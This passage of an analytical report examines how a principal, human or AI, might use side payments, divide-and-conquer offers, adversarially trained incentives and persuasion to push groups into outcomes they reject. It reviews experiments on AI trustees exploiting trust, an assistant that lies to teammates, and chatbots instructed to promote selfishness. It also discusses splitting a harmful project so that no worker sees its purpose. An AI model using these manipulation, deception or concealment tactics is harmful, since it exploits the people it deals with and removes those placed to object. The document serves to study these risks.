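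A little arithmetic shows how much trust a buyer needs. Suppose she receives an offer of *x* and believes that the other buyer will refuse with probability *q*. Signing earns her 165 + *x*, and refusing earns her 165 + 335*q* on average, so she should refuse if

*q* > *x* / 335.

At the average equal offer of 194 points, a buyer needs to be about 58 percent sure that the other buyer will refuse before refusing is the better bet. About 65 percent of buyers refused equal offers, so refusing was, roughly speaking, slightly better, but more than a third signed. Wohlschlegel (2012), commenting on related experiments in *Exclusive dealing and market foreclosure*, suggests that buyers want to avoid being the only one to refuse.

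### What happens when the buyers can talk

The Copenhagen buyers could not reassure each other. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports an earlier, similar game in which some pairs of buyers could tell each other what they intended to do before deciding, though they were not bound to do it. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) gives the standard prediction that such talk should make no difference, since it changes nobody's payoffs.

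Letting buyers talk to each other made a large difference when the seller had to offer both the same payment. Buyers who could not talk often failed to refuse together, which kept the rival out. Talking made exclusion less likely, and sellers responded with more generous offers. When sellers could make unequal offers to buyers who could talk, they used divide-and-conquer, and exclusion was more likely than under equal offers. When buyers could not talk, unequal offers gave the seller no such advantage, probably because equal offers already worked well enough.

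The Copenhagen payoffs help to explain this pattern. Under equal offers, "both refuse" is an equilibrium, so a buyer who promises to refuse, and believes the other's promise, wants to keep her word. She also has no reason to lie, because if she plans to sign, she will earn 165 plus her payment whatever the other buyer does. Both buyers want the same outcome and lack only confidence in each other, which a short exchange can provide. Talking leaves both equilibria in place, as the theory predicts, but it may still change which one people choose.

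Offering one buyer 336 points removes the equilibrium in which both refuse, because she then earns 501 by signing and at most 500 by refusing. She profits from breaking her promise to refuse even if she trusts the other buyer completely. Dal Bó's token payment to the three neighbours works the same way. A rule against unequal offers and a chance to talk therefore strengthen each other, because the rule keeps joint refusal worthwhile for both buyers and talking helps them reach it.

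The rival who loses from the contracts can also help prevent exclusion. In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, Landeo and Spier (2012) added a fourth player as the rival. She made no decisions and earned money only if both buyers refused. In some sessions, she could send both buyers messages in her own words after they had seen their offers. Allowing these messages made exclusion less likely and again led sellers to make more generous offers.

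Both of Landeo and Spier's experiments also compared offers from a human seller with offers from a computer. The computer followed the pattern of human sellers' offers in earlier sessions, and buyers knew they were dealing with a computer. Exclusion was more likely with a human seller, although the 2009 experiment reports this effect for buyers who could talk. Landeo suggests that a fair-looking offer from a person makes people want to give something back, at the expense of a rival they never see. An AI that people recognise as a machine might then get less goodwill for the same money. But the computer in these experiments could not bargain or explain itself, so the results are weak evidence about an AI that can.

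The evidence on secret offers is less clear. Landeo and Spier (2008) report in the working-paper version of their first study, *Naked Exclusion*, that secrecy reduced the seller's power to exclude the rival profitably. Boone and colleagues also tested simultaneous offers where each buyer saw only their own. The exclusion rate did not differ significantly from the rates in their other simultaneous versions, but exclusion cost the seller less than under equal offers. When the seller approached the buyers in turn, secrecy did not significantly affect exclusion.

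A supplier who sells to two competing shops, as in Segal's example, has a clearer reason to avoid secrecy. Landeo describes a test of this by Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001). When both shops could see both contracts, total output and profit stayed close to the monopoly level, which is what the supplier wants. With private contracts, she had trouble convincing either shop that she would hold back supply. When they received an unexpected private offer, some shops behaved as if the other shop had received the same offer, and others as if it had received the usual one. A principal who relies on private offers would have to guess which of these assumptions each recipient will make.

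### Would the winners help the losers?

In the exclusion game with equal offers, both buyers gain by refusing together, but divide-and-conquer is harder to resist when the person whose help is needed profits from the scheme. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, studied this with a leader who can take money from a victim and share some of it with a beneficiary. The victim and the beneficiary can stop the leader only by resisting together, and resistance is costly. A selfish beneficiary would keep the money and not help the victim resist.

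Joint resistance succeeded in 15 percent of cases when the players could send only restricted messages, and in 58 percent when they could write freely to each other. The beneficiary gives something up by resisting, so talk must have done more here than it did for the buyers, who shared the same interest and only needed reassurance. The victim has to find out whether the beneficiary cares enough to resist, or persuade him to.

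Earlier experiments with this kind of game support the same conclusion. When people played only once, even restricted messages reduced exploitation at least as much as repeated play without messages did. The messages helped people who were willing to pay to punish unfairness find each other. Repetition alone did little to stop the leader, and joint resistance in repeated games depended heavily on whether the beneficiary announced that he would resist.

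In the previous section, an outsider offered three people 10, 6 and 2, and the first came out slightly ahead. If people like Cason and Mui's beneficiaries are common, the outsider cannot count on the first person's support once the other two have had a chance to talk to him. Still, even with free-form messages, there was no successful resistance in more than 40 percent of cases, in groups where only two people had to agree.

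### Do market offers weaken conscience?

A principal's offers may also change how much people care about the harm. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech gave participants a choice between receiving 10 euros and saving a real laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus and would have been killed without the experiment. About 46 percent of people who decided alone took the money. In another condition, a seller who held a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse was killed if they made a deal. About 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, about 76 percent were.

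The gap is large, but the experiment does not isolate its cause. Sellers in the markets bargained over several rounds, whereas people in the individual condition chose once, so repetition may account for some of the difference. A much larger project gives reason to expect a smaller effect. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They ran 45 of the 95 designs, chosen at random, online with 18,123 participants. Competition did make behaviour worse on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect varied so much between designs that a single design could easily have shown a large effect or none.

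People in a market also have the excuse that if they refuse, someone else will do it anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested this excuse and found that people were more likely to take a selfish action when somebody else could take it instead, but not if a social norm clearly condemned the action. A principal would therefore do best with actions that people have not yet learned to disapprove of. For example, the villagers would be easier to recruit for pumping water to sell than for theft, at least until they have seen a well run dry and learned to disapprove of pumping too.

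The excuse that refusing would change nothing is more persuasive when it is true. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) reports an experiment in which people were put into groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. If anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died. More people took it than when each person decided alone whether a single mouse would die. If each person had a 46 percent chance of taking the money, the rate in the earlier experiment, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or less than 1 percent. Each person can therefore see that refusing will almost certainly not save the mice. Pivotal contracts and simple offers to large electorates depend on the same reasoning, which in this experiment made people more willing to kill animals, not just less willing to forgo money.

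These experiments measure concern for outsiders, since the mice did not belong to the people who took the money. They show how far conscience restrains people, but not whether members of a group would take money to act against their own common interest.

### Payments that backfire

More than half of the people who decided alone in *Morals and Markets* turned down 10 euros. Money can also make people less willing to do something they would have done for nothing. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey in a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. About half of the residents said they would accept it. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation, only about a quarter did. The answers weren't binding, but the situation is unusually close to the one this report considers, because an outside party offered residents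 money to accept a shared risk. Many had apparently been willing out of a sense of duty, which the money displaced.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar effect at Israeli day-care centres, where some parents collected their children late and kept the staff waiting. Six of ten centres introduced a small fine for lateness. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service and so no longer felt guilty about being late.

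Small payments may insult people who would have helped a principal for free, as they seem to have done in Switzerland. But a principal who wants people to neglect an obligation can sometimes get them to do so by charging a small fee for neglecting it. If the village charged households a small fee for pumping beyond their needs, some might pump more without feeling guilty, and they could keep doing so after the fee was removed.

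Many people also base their behaviour on what others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would put into a common project for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and about 30 percent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Conditional cooperators protect a group as long as they see others cooperating. A principal might therefore start with the free riders, who sell for little, and let everyone else watch. Households that had held back out of loyalty to their neighbours would then have less reason to do so, without her paying them anything extra.

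### How many people have to say yes?

In the Copenhagen experiment with equal offers, only 35 percent of buyers signed, yet the seller kept the rival out 53 percent of the time because one signature was enough. Both buyers signed in only about 17 percent of rounds, so if the seller had needed both signatures and buyers had behaved the same way, her success rate would have been about two thirds lower. Consistent with this, an experiment by Smith (2011), which Landeo summarises, found that exclusion became less common when the seller had to sign up a larger fraction of the buyers, while the number of buyers in itself had no clear effect.

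The same acceptance rate can therefore make a scheme almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how many people already support the proposal. Suppose that each person accepts an offer with a probability of 35 percent, independently of the others. In an assembly of 101 members who all oppose a proposal, the chance of getting 51 votes is about one in a thousand. If 45 members already support it, the principal needs only 6 of the 56 opponents and could expect about 20 to accept. But in that case almost half the assembly already wanted the proposal, so it is not an outcome that nearly everyone rejects.

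The aquifer has no such threshold. If only ten of the thirty households sell, the water table falls more slowly than if all of them do. But ten households with larger pumps could drain it by themselves, and the other twenty could not prevent this by refusing to sell. A principal who needs only one person to carry out a harmful task, and can keep asking, needs an even smaller share of people to accept.

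None of the experiments described here used a pivotal contract, so we can only infer how voters would respond to one. The closest comparison is with the second buyers who were certain to earn more by signing, 70 to 75 percent of whom signed. If the three neighbours voted yes at that rate, the developer would win the vote about four times out of five. She would still win if exactly one neighbour voted no, but would then owe the other two a total of 202. That would happen more than 40 percent of the time, for an average cost of nearly 90. In an assembly of 101 that voted yes at the same rate, the yes votes would almost always exceed 51, so the 25 to 30 percent who voted no would neither stop her nor cost her much.

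## Can an AI design incentives that steer people better than a human could?

An AI's clearest advantage over a human principal is that it needs few resources to deal with each person. Some evidence also suggests that trained systems can choose incentives well. In small laboratory games, they have steered volunteers towards a particular option and produced rules for sharing money that players preferred to the decisions of human referees. None of these experiments tried to lead a group to a result that all its members reject.

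### What each recipient costs

Suppose someone at the bottling company needs half an hour to negotiate a deal with each household, and her time costs $30 an hour. Negotiating with thirty households would cost $450 on top of the payments. Negotiating with a million people would cost $15 million and take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. If an AI agent could negotiate each deal for ten cents, a million deals would cost $100,000, and many copies of the agent could work at once.

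In a large electorate of the kind Neeman describes, a vote might sell for $1. A buyer who also spends $15 of her time on each voter pays sixteen times the price of the votes. These prices are only illustrative, but they show that the expense of talking to people one by one gives large groups some protection. An AI would matter most by removing that expense, which it could do without understanding people any better than a human does.

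In a simple example, knowing exactly what each person would accept only halves the principal's bill. Suppose she needs 500 of 1,000 people, and the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If she has to offer everyone the same price, she offers 50 and pays 25,000. If she knew every person's price, she could pay the 500 people with the lowest prices an average of 25 each, or 12,500 in total. A real estimate would save less, and it would also have to allow for people like the Copenhagen buyers who turned down offers that were certain to leave them better off.

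An AI can also make it less work to check what people did, for example by reading meter photographs and delivery records. But it needs a record of what each person did, so it can't check votes in a secret ballot any better than a human can.

### Promises and hidden purposes

A human developer can lock her money in a smart contract as easily as an AI agent can, so the AI has little advantage in making credible promises. The contract can act only on facts recorded on the blockchain. It can count votes cast there, but a person or a sensor has to report how many tanks a household has pumped, and the recipients have to trust that report. Without a smart contract, an AI's promise depends on whoever can alter the program or switch it off.

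An AI agent may be better than a human at splitting a project among people who don't know its purpose. Suppose the buyer wants a pipeline that will drain the aquifer. One contractor surveys the route, another orders the pumps, and a third applies for permission to lay irrigation pipe. People can divide work this way too, but on a large project they need managers who understand how the parts fit together, and any of those managers can refuse or warn the village. An AI agent that could plan the parts, write the instructions and check the results would need fewer people who know the purpose, and perhaps none. That may matter more than the saving in wages, because it removes the people best placed to object.

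Splitting has drawbacks. Contractors who don't know the purpose can't correct a mistake in their instructions, and they may work out the truth if they compare notes. People can also see some harms for themselves. The villagers, for example, can watch the water level fall in their wells, whatever anyone has told them about the pipe.

### What an AI lacks

A computer program has no standing in the agency law that Kolt cites, so an AI acting alone can't rely on a court to hold people to a deal. This rules out schemes such as the exclusionary contract, because a customer could take the payment and then buy from the rival anyway. The AI would have to buy things that people hand over on the spot, as with water. The recipients couldn't sue anyone if the money didn't arrive, so they would want it in advance or on deposit. The AI's disadvantage compared with a human is smallest when the deal is illegal,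 because a human who buys votes can't go to court either.

Reputation and money are further obstacles. People might take a well-known developer at her word, but they have less reason to believe an anonymous program. A deposit would reassure them if the AI had the money. Since an AI legally owns nothing, it would have to get the money from its operator, from customers or by theft, any of which could expose it.

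Nearly all these obstacles disappear when the AI works for a firm. The bottling company has a bank account and a well-known name, and its managers can sign contracts. An AI that serves a company can negotiate easily and also rely on the company's legal standing. The obstacles therefore mainly affect an AI with a goal of its own, which would have good reason to work through a person or a company.

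### How to train a system to steer people

Cheap labour doesn't ensure well-chosen incentives. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a machine could find effective ones by trial and error. This takes far more practice than volunteers can provide, so the researchers first built a model to stand in for them.

The researchers trained a small recurrent neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. At each step, this one received a person's last choice, the reward for it and what was now on the screen, then updated its summary and gave a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusted the network to give people's actual choices the highest probabilities it could.

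They then froze this network and trained a second system, the adversary, against it. At each step, the adversary chose a reward or the next picture, and the stand-in responded. The adversary's score depended on how well the responses served its objective. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, leads a system to favour actions that raise its total score. Because the total covered the whole task, the adversary could give up something early to gain more later.

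Finally, the researchers tried the adversary on new volunteers. In two of the three tasks, the stand-in tracked each volunteer's choices and passed a summary to the adversary, which could then respond to that person's history.

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and a smiling face appeared when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would win. It had to give each square exactly 25 wins, so it couldn't make the target square win more often. The researchers built the stand-in from 484 people's records and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70 percent of the time. The adversary assigned wins to the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one.

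This depended on data about real people. In simulations, the adversary trained on human choices achieved 76 percent against the human stand-in but only 55 percent against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. An adversary trained on Q-learning achieved 73 percent against that algorithm but only 58 percent against the human stand-in. A principal with a simple textbook model of learning might therefore steer real people poorly.

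The researchers compared the 70 percent figure with an even split, not with a control group or a reward schedule that a person had designed. The steering also didn't necessarily leave the volunteers worse off, because someone who chose the same square throughout would have won 25 cents, whichever square it was.

The second task involved attention more than incentives. People saw 350 pictures, 90 percent of them of one kind, and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare pictures and had no information about the individual. The 139 volunteers who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare pictures near the end, where people make more mistakes.

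### Winning trust and then using it

The third task comes closest to leading people into a loss. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, so the investor gains only if the trustee returns more than a third.

The volunteers played as investors and the adversary played as the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Dezfouli and his co-authors trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it sometimes returned as much as 75 percent to encourage them. It earned significantly more than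 a trustee that repaid at random, and the researchers had used data from those random games to build the stand-in.

They trained a second version to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible and tested it on 155 people. The gap between the players was significantly smaller than in the other conditions. They used the same training method for both trustees and changed only the score.

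A human swindler would recognise the greedy trustee's strategy. The experiment shows that a machine can find this strategy without being taught it, but it doesn't show that a machine uses it better than a human would, because no human trustee played with the same aim. The investors also had little protection, since they couldn't ask earlier investors about the trustee or take their money elsewhere. Each unit was worth one cent, so they had little reason to be careful.

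A later paper, *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), examined how such steering changes people's choices by fitting even smaller networks, with four internal units, to behaviour in the two-option and picture tasks. It calculated where a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. Under adversarial rewards, the settling point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11. Read as log-odds, this means the probability of choosing one of the options rose from about 44 to 75 percent. On this account, the adversary changes a person's general leaning and does not need to steer each choice separately.

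About 36 percent of people resisted, and each person's settling point before any manipulation helped predict whether they would (the correlation with susceptibility was −0.60). George and colleagues propose using the method to audit systems that control rewards, by flagging users whose settling points have drifted outside the normal range. But a principal with the same records could use the method to find the people who are easiest to manipulate.

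### Rules that groups preferred

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to groups and compared the result with human decisions. Participants played the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, except that a referee could divide the proceeds unequally. In each group of four, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the group.

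The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI to divide the proceeds using the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. Real players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. They did not know which rule was the AI's.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of players who voted for the AI's rule |
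|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that players contribute | 54.5% |
| A rule from the same system, trained on perfectly rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of their coins. The AI's rule took account of how much each player had, and it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

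This is the most direct evidence that an AI can design incentives better than people can, but the human referees were not experts and had far less practice than the AI. The strongest alternative was the principle, already worked out by philosophers, that people should be rewarded according to the fraction they give. The AI did only slightly better than this principle, and in the most unequal groups there was no reliable difference.

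The rule trained on rational players failed. In unequal groups, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. The payment schemes of Dal Bó and Segal also assume rational recipients, so a principal with good data on how people actually behave might improve on them considerably.

### Keeping a shared pool alive

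The village's problem is closer to the one in Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. A manager divides a pool of up to 200 units among four players, each of whom chooses how many units to return and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40 percent before the next round. If the players return about 71 percent of a full pool, it fills up again, and they can keep 57 units between them every round. But if the manager always divides the pool equally, a player who returns one unit gets only 0.35 back in the next round, so a selfish player returns nothing.

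The researchers again trained networks to imitate people. They then trained an AI manager to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, and compared it with three fixed rules in games with real players. The table shows the results for 40 groups under each rule. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

| How the manager divides the pool | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still active at the end of those games | Gini coefficient (approximate) |
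|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | all four | 0.1 |
| Half equally, half by what players returned | 30% | all four | 0.1 |
| By what players returned | 60% | never all four | 0.4 |
| As the AI decides | 65% | all four in more than half of them | 0.2 |

When the AI divided the pool, players kept about 150 percent more than under the best fixed rule, which divided it according to what each player had returned. That rule permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing even once. The AI usually excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared the pool more equally when the pool was large.

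Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple rule that people could understand. It mixes equal shares with shares based on returns, and gives equal shares a weight of

(*R* / 200)²²,

where *R* is the size of the pool. At 160 units the weight is less than 1 percent, and at 190 it is about 32 percent. In a second experiment, this rule did as well as the AI. A retrained AI then produced somewhat more money in a third, but players thought the simple rule fairer and preferred to play under it again. Much of the AI's advantage thus lay in discovering the pattern, which people could then copy. A human principal could copy a harmful pattern just as easily.

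### If the aim were harmful

The training method works with many aims, as the greedy and fair trustees show. Someone could train a manager to empty the shared pool, but they would hardly need to, because with equal shares 95 percent of the games collapsed even though nobody was trying to ruin them. A harmful principal would have a harder time in a group that already protects itself, such as a village with rules about pumping.

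This success may not carry over to leading people into a loss. In the two studies by Koster and colleagues, the AI was trying to give players more money or a rule they liked, so players who came to understand it had reason to go along. When groups played three games in a row under the AI manager, they earned more as they gained experience. People being led into a loss would have reason to resist once they understood what was happening. The AI managers also had powers that a buyer writing letters to a village lacks. They controlled everything the group had to share, and players could not talk to each other or replace the manager during a game.

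*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research partly by the same people, describes further weaknesses. Networks that imitate people can predict badly in situations unlike those they trained on. In particular, they don't account for a group's shift from one equilibrium to another. That is a serious gap for a principal who wants to turn a cooperative group into a selfish one, since her records would mostly show cooperation. The review also warns that participants may behave strategically to disrupt the finished rule or influence its training. It describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

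It is also unclear whether these results would hold in larger groups. *Democratic AI* and the shared-pool study used groups of four. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes it as an open question whether such a system can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources in overlapping local networks, as villagers with neighbouring wells do. Destroying cooperation in such networks is a separate problem, and probably an easier one for the principal.

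### Payments that shrink over time

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general, theoretical account of which outcomes a principal can reach cheaply. In its model, people play the same game many times while the principal watches and pays them. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by making the best single choice in every round. The model assumes only that average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Players don't have to reason about each other, as long as they don't keep making choices that pay badly.

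The target must already be an equilibrium of the game without payments. The researchers have better outcomes in mind, but their proof doesn't require the target to be good for anyone. Suppose three households maintain a dam, which holds only if all three work on it each month. A household earns 1 if all three work, 0 if it works and another stays home, and 0.5 if it stays home. "All work" and "all stay home" are both equilibria. An outsider who wants the dam to fail pays each household that stays home a small bonus, α, and another 1 if any other household worked.

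| How many of the other two stay at home | Working | Staying at home, no payment | Staying at home, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 + α |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 + α |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + α |

Staying at home now pays better whatever the others do. Once all three stay at home, the outsider owes only the bonus. The scheme resembles the pivotal contract because the outsider owes the large payment only when somebody departs from the outcome the outsider wants.

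The average payment can shrink for the following reason. In any game of this kind, a player who departs from the target loses at least α each time, so a player whose total regret stays below some amount *r* can do so only about *r*/α times. That limits how often the outsider has to pay the large compensation. A smaller bonus is cheaper but permits more departures, and Zhang and colleagues choose α to balance the two costs. If each of *n* players has a regret of at most *R*(*T*) after *T* rounds, in the paper's normalised units, the average payment to a player is at most

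4 × √(*n* × *R*(*T*) / *T*).

With three players and a regret of √*T*, the limit is about 0.69 a round after 10,000 rounds and 0.07 after 100 million. The total keeps growing, and the paper proves that no fixed total budget can guarantee success, because players could return to their old equilibrium whenever the payments were too small to prevent it, collect the money otherwise, and still have little regret.

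Steering is also harder when people move in turn and the outsider sees only the moves they make, not what they would have done in other circumstances. Zhang and colleagues show that for any fixed cap on the payment per round, there are then games in which she can't steer the players, but that she can steer them if the cap rises with the number of rounds.

A harmful principal can steer people cheaply only toward an outcome that is an equilibrium. In the sixfold public goods game, keeping the tokens is not an equilibrium, so the outsider has to keep paying in full every round, and cooperation returns when she stops. Getting households to neglect the dam costs less because no household gains by going back to work alone.

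An AI could easily do the bookkeeping for such a scheme, but the tests so far have used simulated learners in standard games. Real people would have plenty of time to notice what was happening, since a household that made ten relevant choices a day would need nearly three years to reach 10,000 rounds. The three households could restore the dam on any day they all agreed to work and kept their word.

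## Can an AI talk people out of acting for the common good?

The schemes described so far change what people gain. An AI could instead change only what people believe about those gains. The bottling company's AI agent might tell a household that the water table is recovering, that the neighbours are already selling, or that nobody could blame the family for taking the money. It wouldn't always have to lie, since it could truthfully point out that one household's pumping makes almost no difference.

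### Five players and a flood

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. In the study, 1,283 people recruited online played a public goods game with a threshold, mostly in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, worth 5 cents each, and decided how many to contribute towards preventing a flood. If a group of five contributed at least 30 tokens, there was no flood and everyone kept what they had left. If the group fell short, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone lost their tokens for that round. Players saw the group's total but not individual contributions, and they could not talk to each other.

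In the ordinary public goods game, a selfish player does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do. In this game, a selfish player's best choice depends on how much the others contribute, which the player has to guess. If the other four contribute 24 tokens in total, a player who adds 6 keeps 4 for certain. A player who adds nothing has an 80 percent chance of losing all 10 tokens, and so keeps 2 on average. If the others contribute very little, no single player can prevent a shortfall, and any contribution is wasted.

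Suppose a player believes that the others will contribute exactly 24 tokens with probability *p*, and will otherwise fall hopelessly short. Contributing 6 then earns

0.8 + 3.2*p*

on average, and contributing nothing earns 2, so contributing is better if *p* is above 37.5 percent. An AI that lowers the player's confidence in the others from 50 to 30 percent changes the best choice without changing any payoff.

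In the control groups, players simply chose how much to contribute. In the other groups, they made a provisional choice, either read a short message recommending high contributions or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made their final choice. Møller and colleagues instructed some assistants to raise contributions and others to lower them. Some assistants also tailored their arguments to a questionnaire on how each player liked to divide money with a stranger. The tailored assistants that promoted selfishness were instructed to warn cooperative players that others would exploit them, and to play down the risk of a flood when talking to self-interested players. All the players in a group had the same kind of assistant.

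| Treatment | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group reached the threshold, out of five | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message recommending high contributions | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| AI promoting cooperation | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| AI promoting cooperation, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| AI promoting selfishness | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
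| AI promoting selfishness, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The tailored selfish assistants lowered contributions by less than one token per player, yet the groups reached the threshold in only 41 percent of rounds, compared with 75 percent in the control groups. Five players contributing the control groups' average would give a total of 31.5 tokens, barely more than the threshold, so a small reduction by everyone was enough to make a group miss it. Players held back more tokens but lost them more often, and their average bonus fell by 28 percent. They would surely have voted against that result, and the assistants caused it without paying anybody.

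For example, one player had contributed 8 tokens when the group's total was 31, and reasoned in a message that 7 might still be enough. That is correct if only one person contributes less, but if all five players have the same conversation and each gives up one token, the total drops to 26.

### Is selfishness easier to sell?

The assistants that promoted cooperation had an effect mainly in the first few rounds, although the chats continued throughout the game. Those that promoted selfishness had a larger effect that lasted all five rounds. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

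The selfish assistants may simply have had a larger effect because they suggested larger changes. They typically suggested contributing 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative assistants suggested about 1 token more. In both directions, average contributions moved by roughly 0.3 tokens for each token of change suggested. The control groups also reached the threshold in three quarters of rounds, so the success rate had more room to fall than to rise.

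The lasting harm is harder to explain away. A likely reason for it is that predictions about other people can be self-fulfilling. If the assistants convince everyone that the others will hold back, everyone contributes less and the group misses the threshold. By the next round, the players have seen for themselves that the others held back. Encouragement has no similar advantage over having no assistant, because groups without one mostly succeeded and so gained confidence on their own. Møller and colleagues found that contributions depended on what had happened in earlier rounds, but they did not test this explanation separately.

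The selfish assistants changed the behaviour of players the questionnaire had classed as cooperative, but had no clear effect on the self-interested ones. A principal could therefore combine persuasion with payment. Conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do, are an obstacle to a principal who pays people to defect. If an AI convinced them they were being exploited, the principal could pay them less to defect.

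The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm required an AI, because no group read a fixed message promoting selfishness and no human tried to persuade anyone. The players were also more isolated than most real groups. The buyers in the exclusion experiments resisted better once they could talk to each other, and five players who could talk might have discovered that their assistants were all giving the same advice.

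### An assistant that uses up its trust

An AI that repeatedly advises a group has to weigh the benefit of each lie against the trust it would lose. For *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues built an assistant that made this calculation. Seventy-five students played a trivia game in teams of three, with the AI as a fourth member. After everyone had answered a question, each student divided influence points among the four members according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points given to members who had answered correctly.

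For the first ten rounds, the assistant was helpful and answered 75 percent of questions correctly. For the next fifteen, it tried to reduce the team's score. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of whichever student had the best record so far, to make the lie look credible. If all three students were right, it told the truth. A planning program chose when to lie by predicting how the students would divide their points after each success or failure.

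Thirteen teams faced a version that made these predictions with a neural network trained on players' behaviour, and their scores fell significantly compared with the first ten rounds. The other twelve teams faced a version based on a simple psychological model of trust, and their scores fell too little to rule out chance. Dezfouli's adversary had also worked better when trained on data about real people than when based on a textbook model.

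None of the teams finished the game with an honest assistant, so other causes, such as tiredness, could explain part of the decline. The students learned to distrust the AI, but only after significant harm, according to Musaffar and colleagues. The researchers still expect the attack to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory, because it depends on knowing quickly and reliably which answers were right. But people who don't find out quickly whether advice was good would also take longer to notice the lies, which weakens this argument.

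*Learning to Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is more about deception than self-interest. The three students shared a single score, so none could gain at the others' expense. The assistant harmed them by misleading them about facts. Møller's assistants instead encouraged players to pursue a real private advantage.

### Persuasion with money at stake

Those two experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did. About 2,900 people received a £1 bonus and could keep it or donate some or all of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some exchanged messages with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group chatted about something neutral.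 The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence, although the canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes.

In the same project, AI systems changed people's political opinions more than championship debaters did, mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages. Under those limits, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. False claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

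The donation result shows that an AI can appeal to conscience as well as to greed, although the donors gave up their own money to help others, and a harmful principal usually wants the reverse. When interviewers offered Swiss residents money to accept a nuclear waste site, the offer seems to have driven out their sense of duty. An AI could instead appeal to that sense of duty, for instance by telling villagers who refuse to sell their water that a drought-stricken town needs it.

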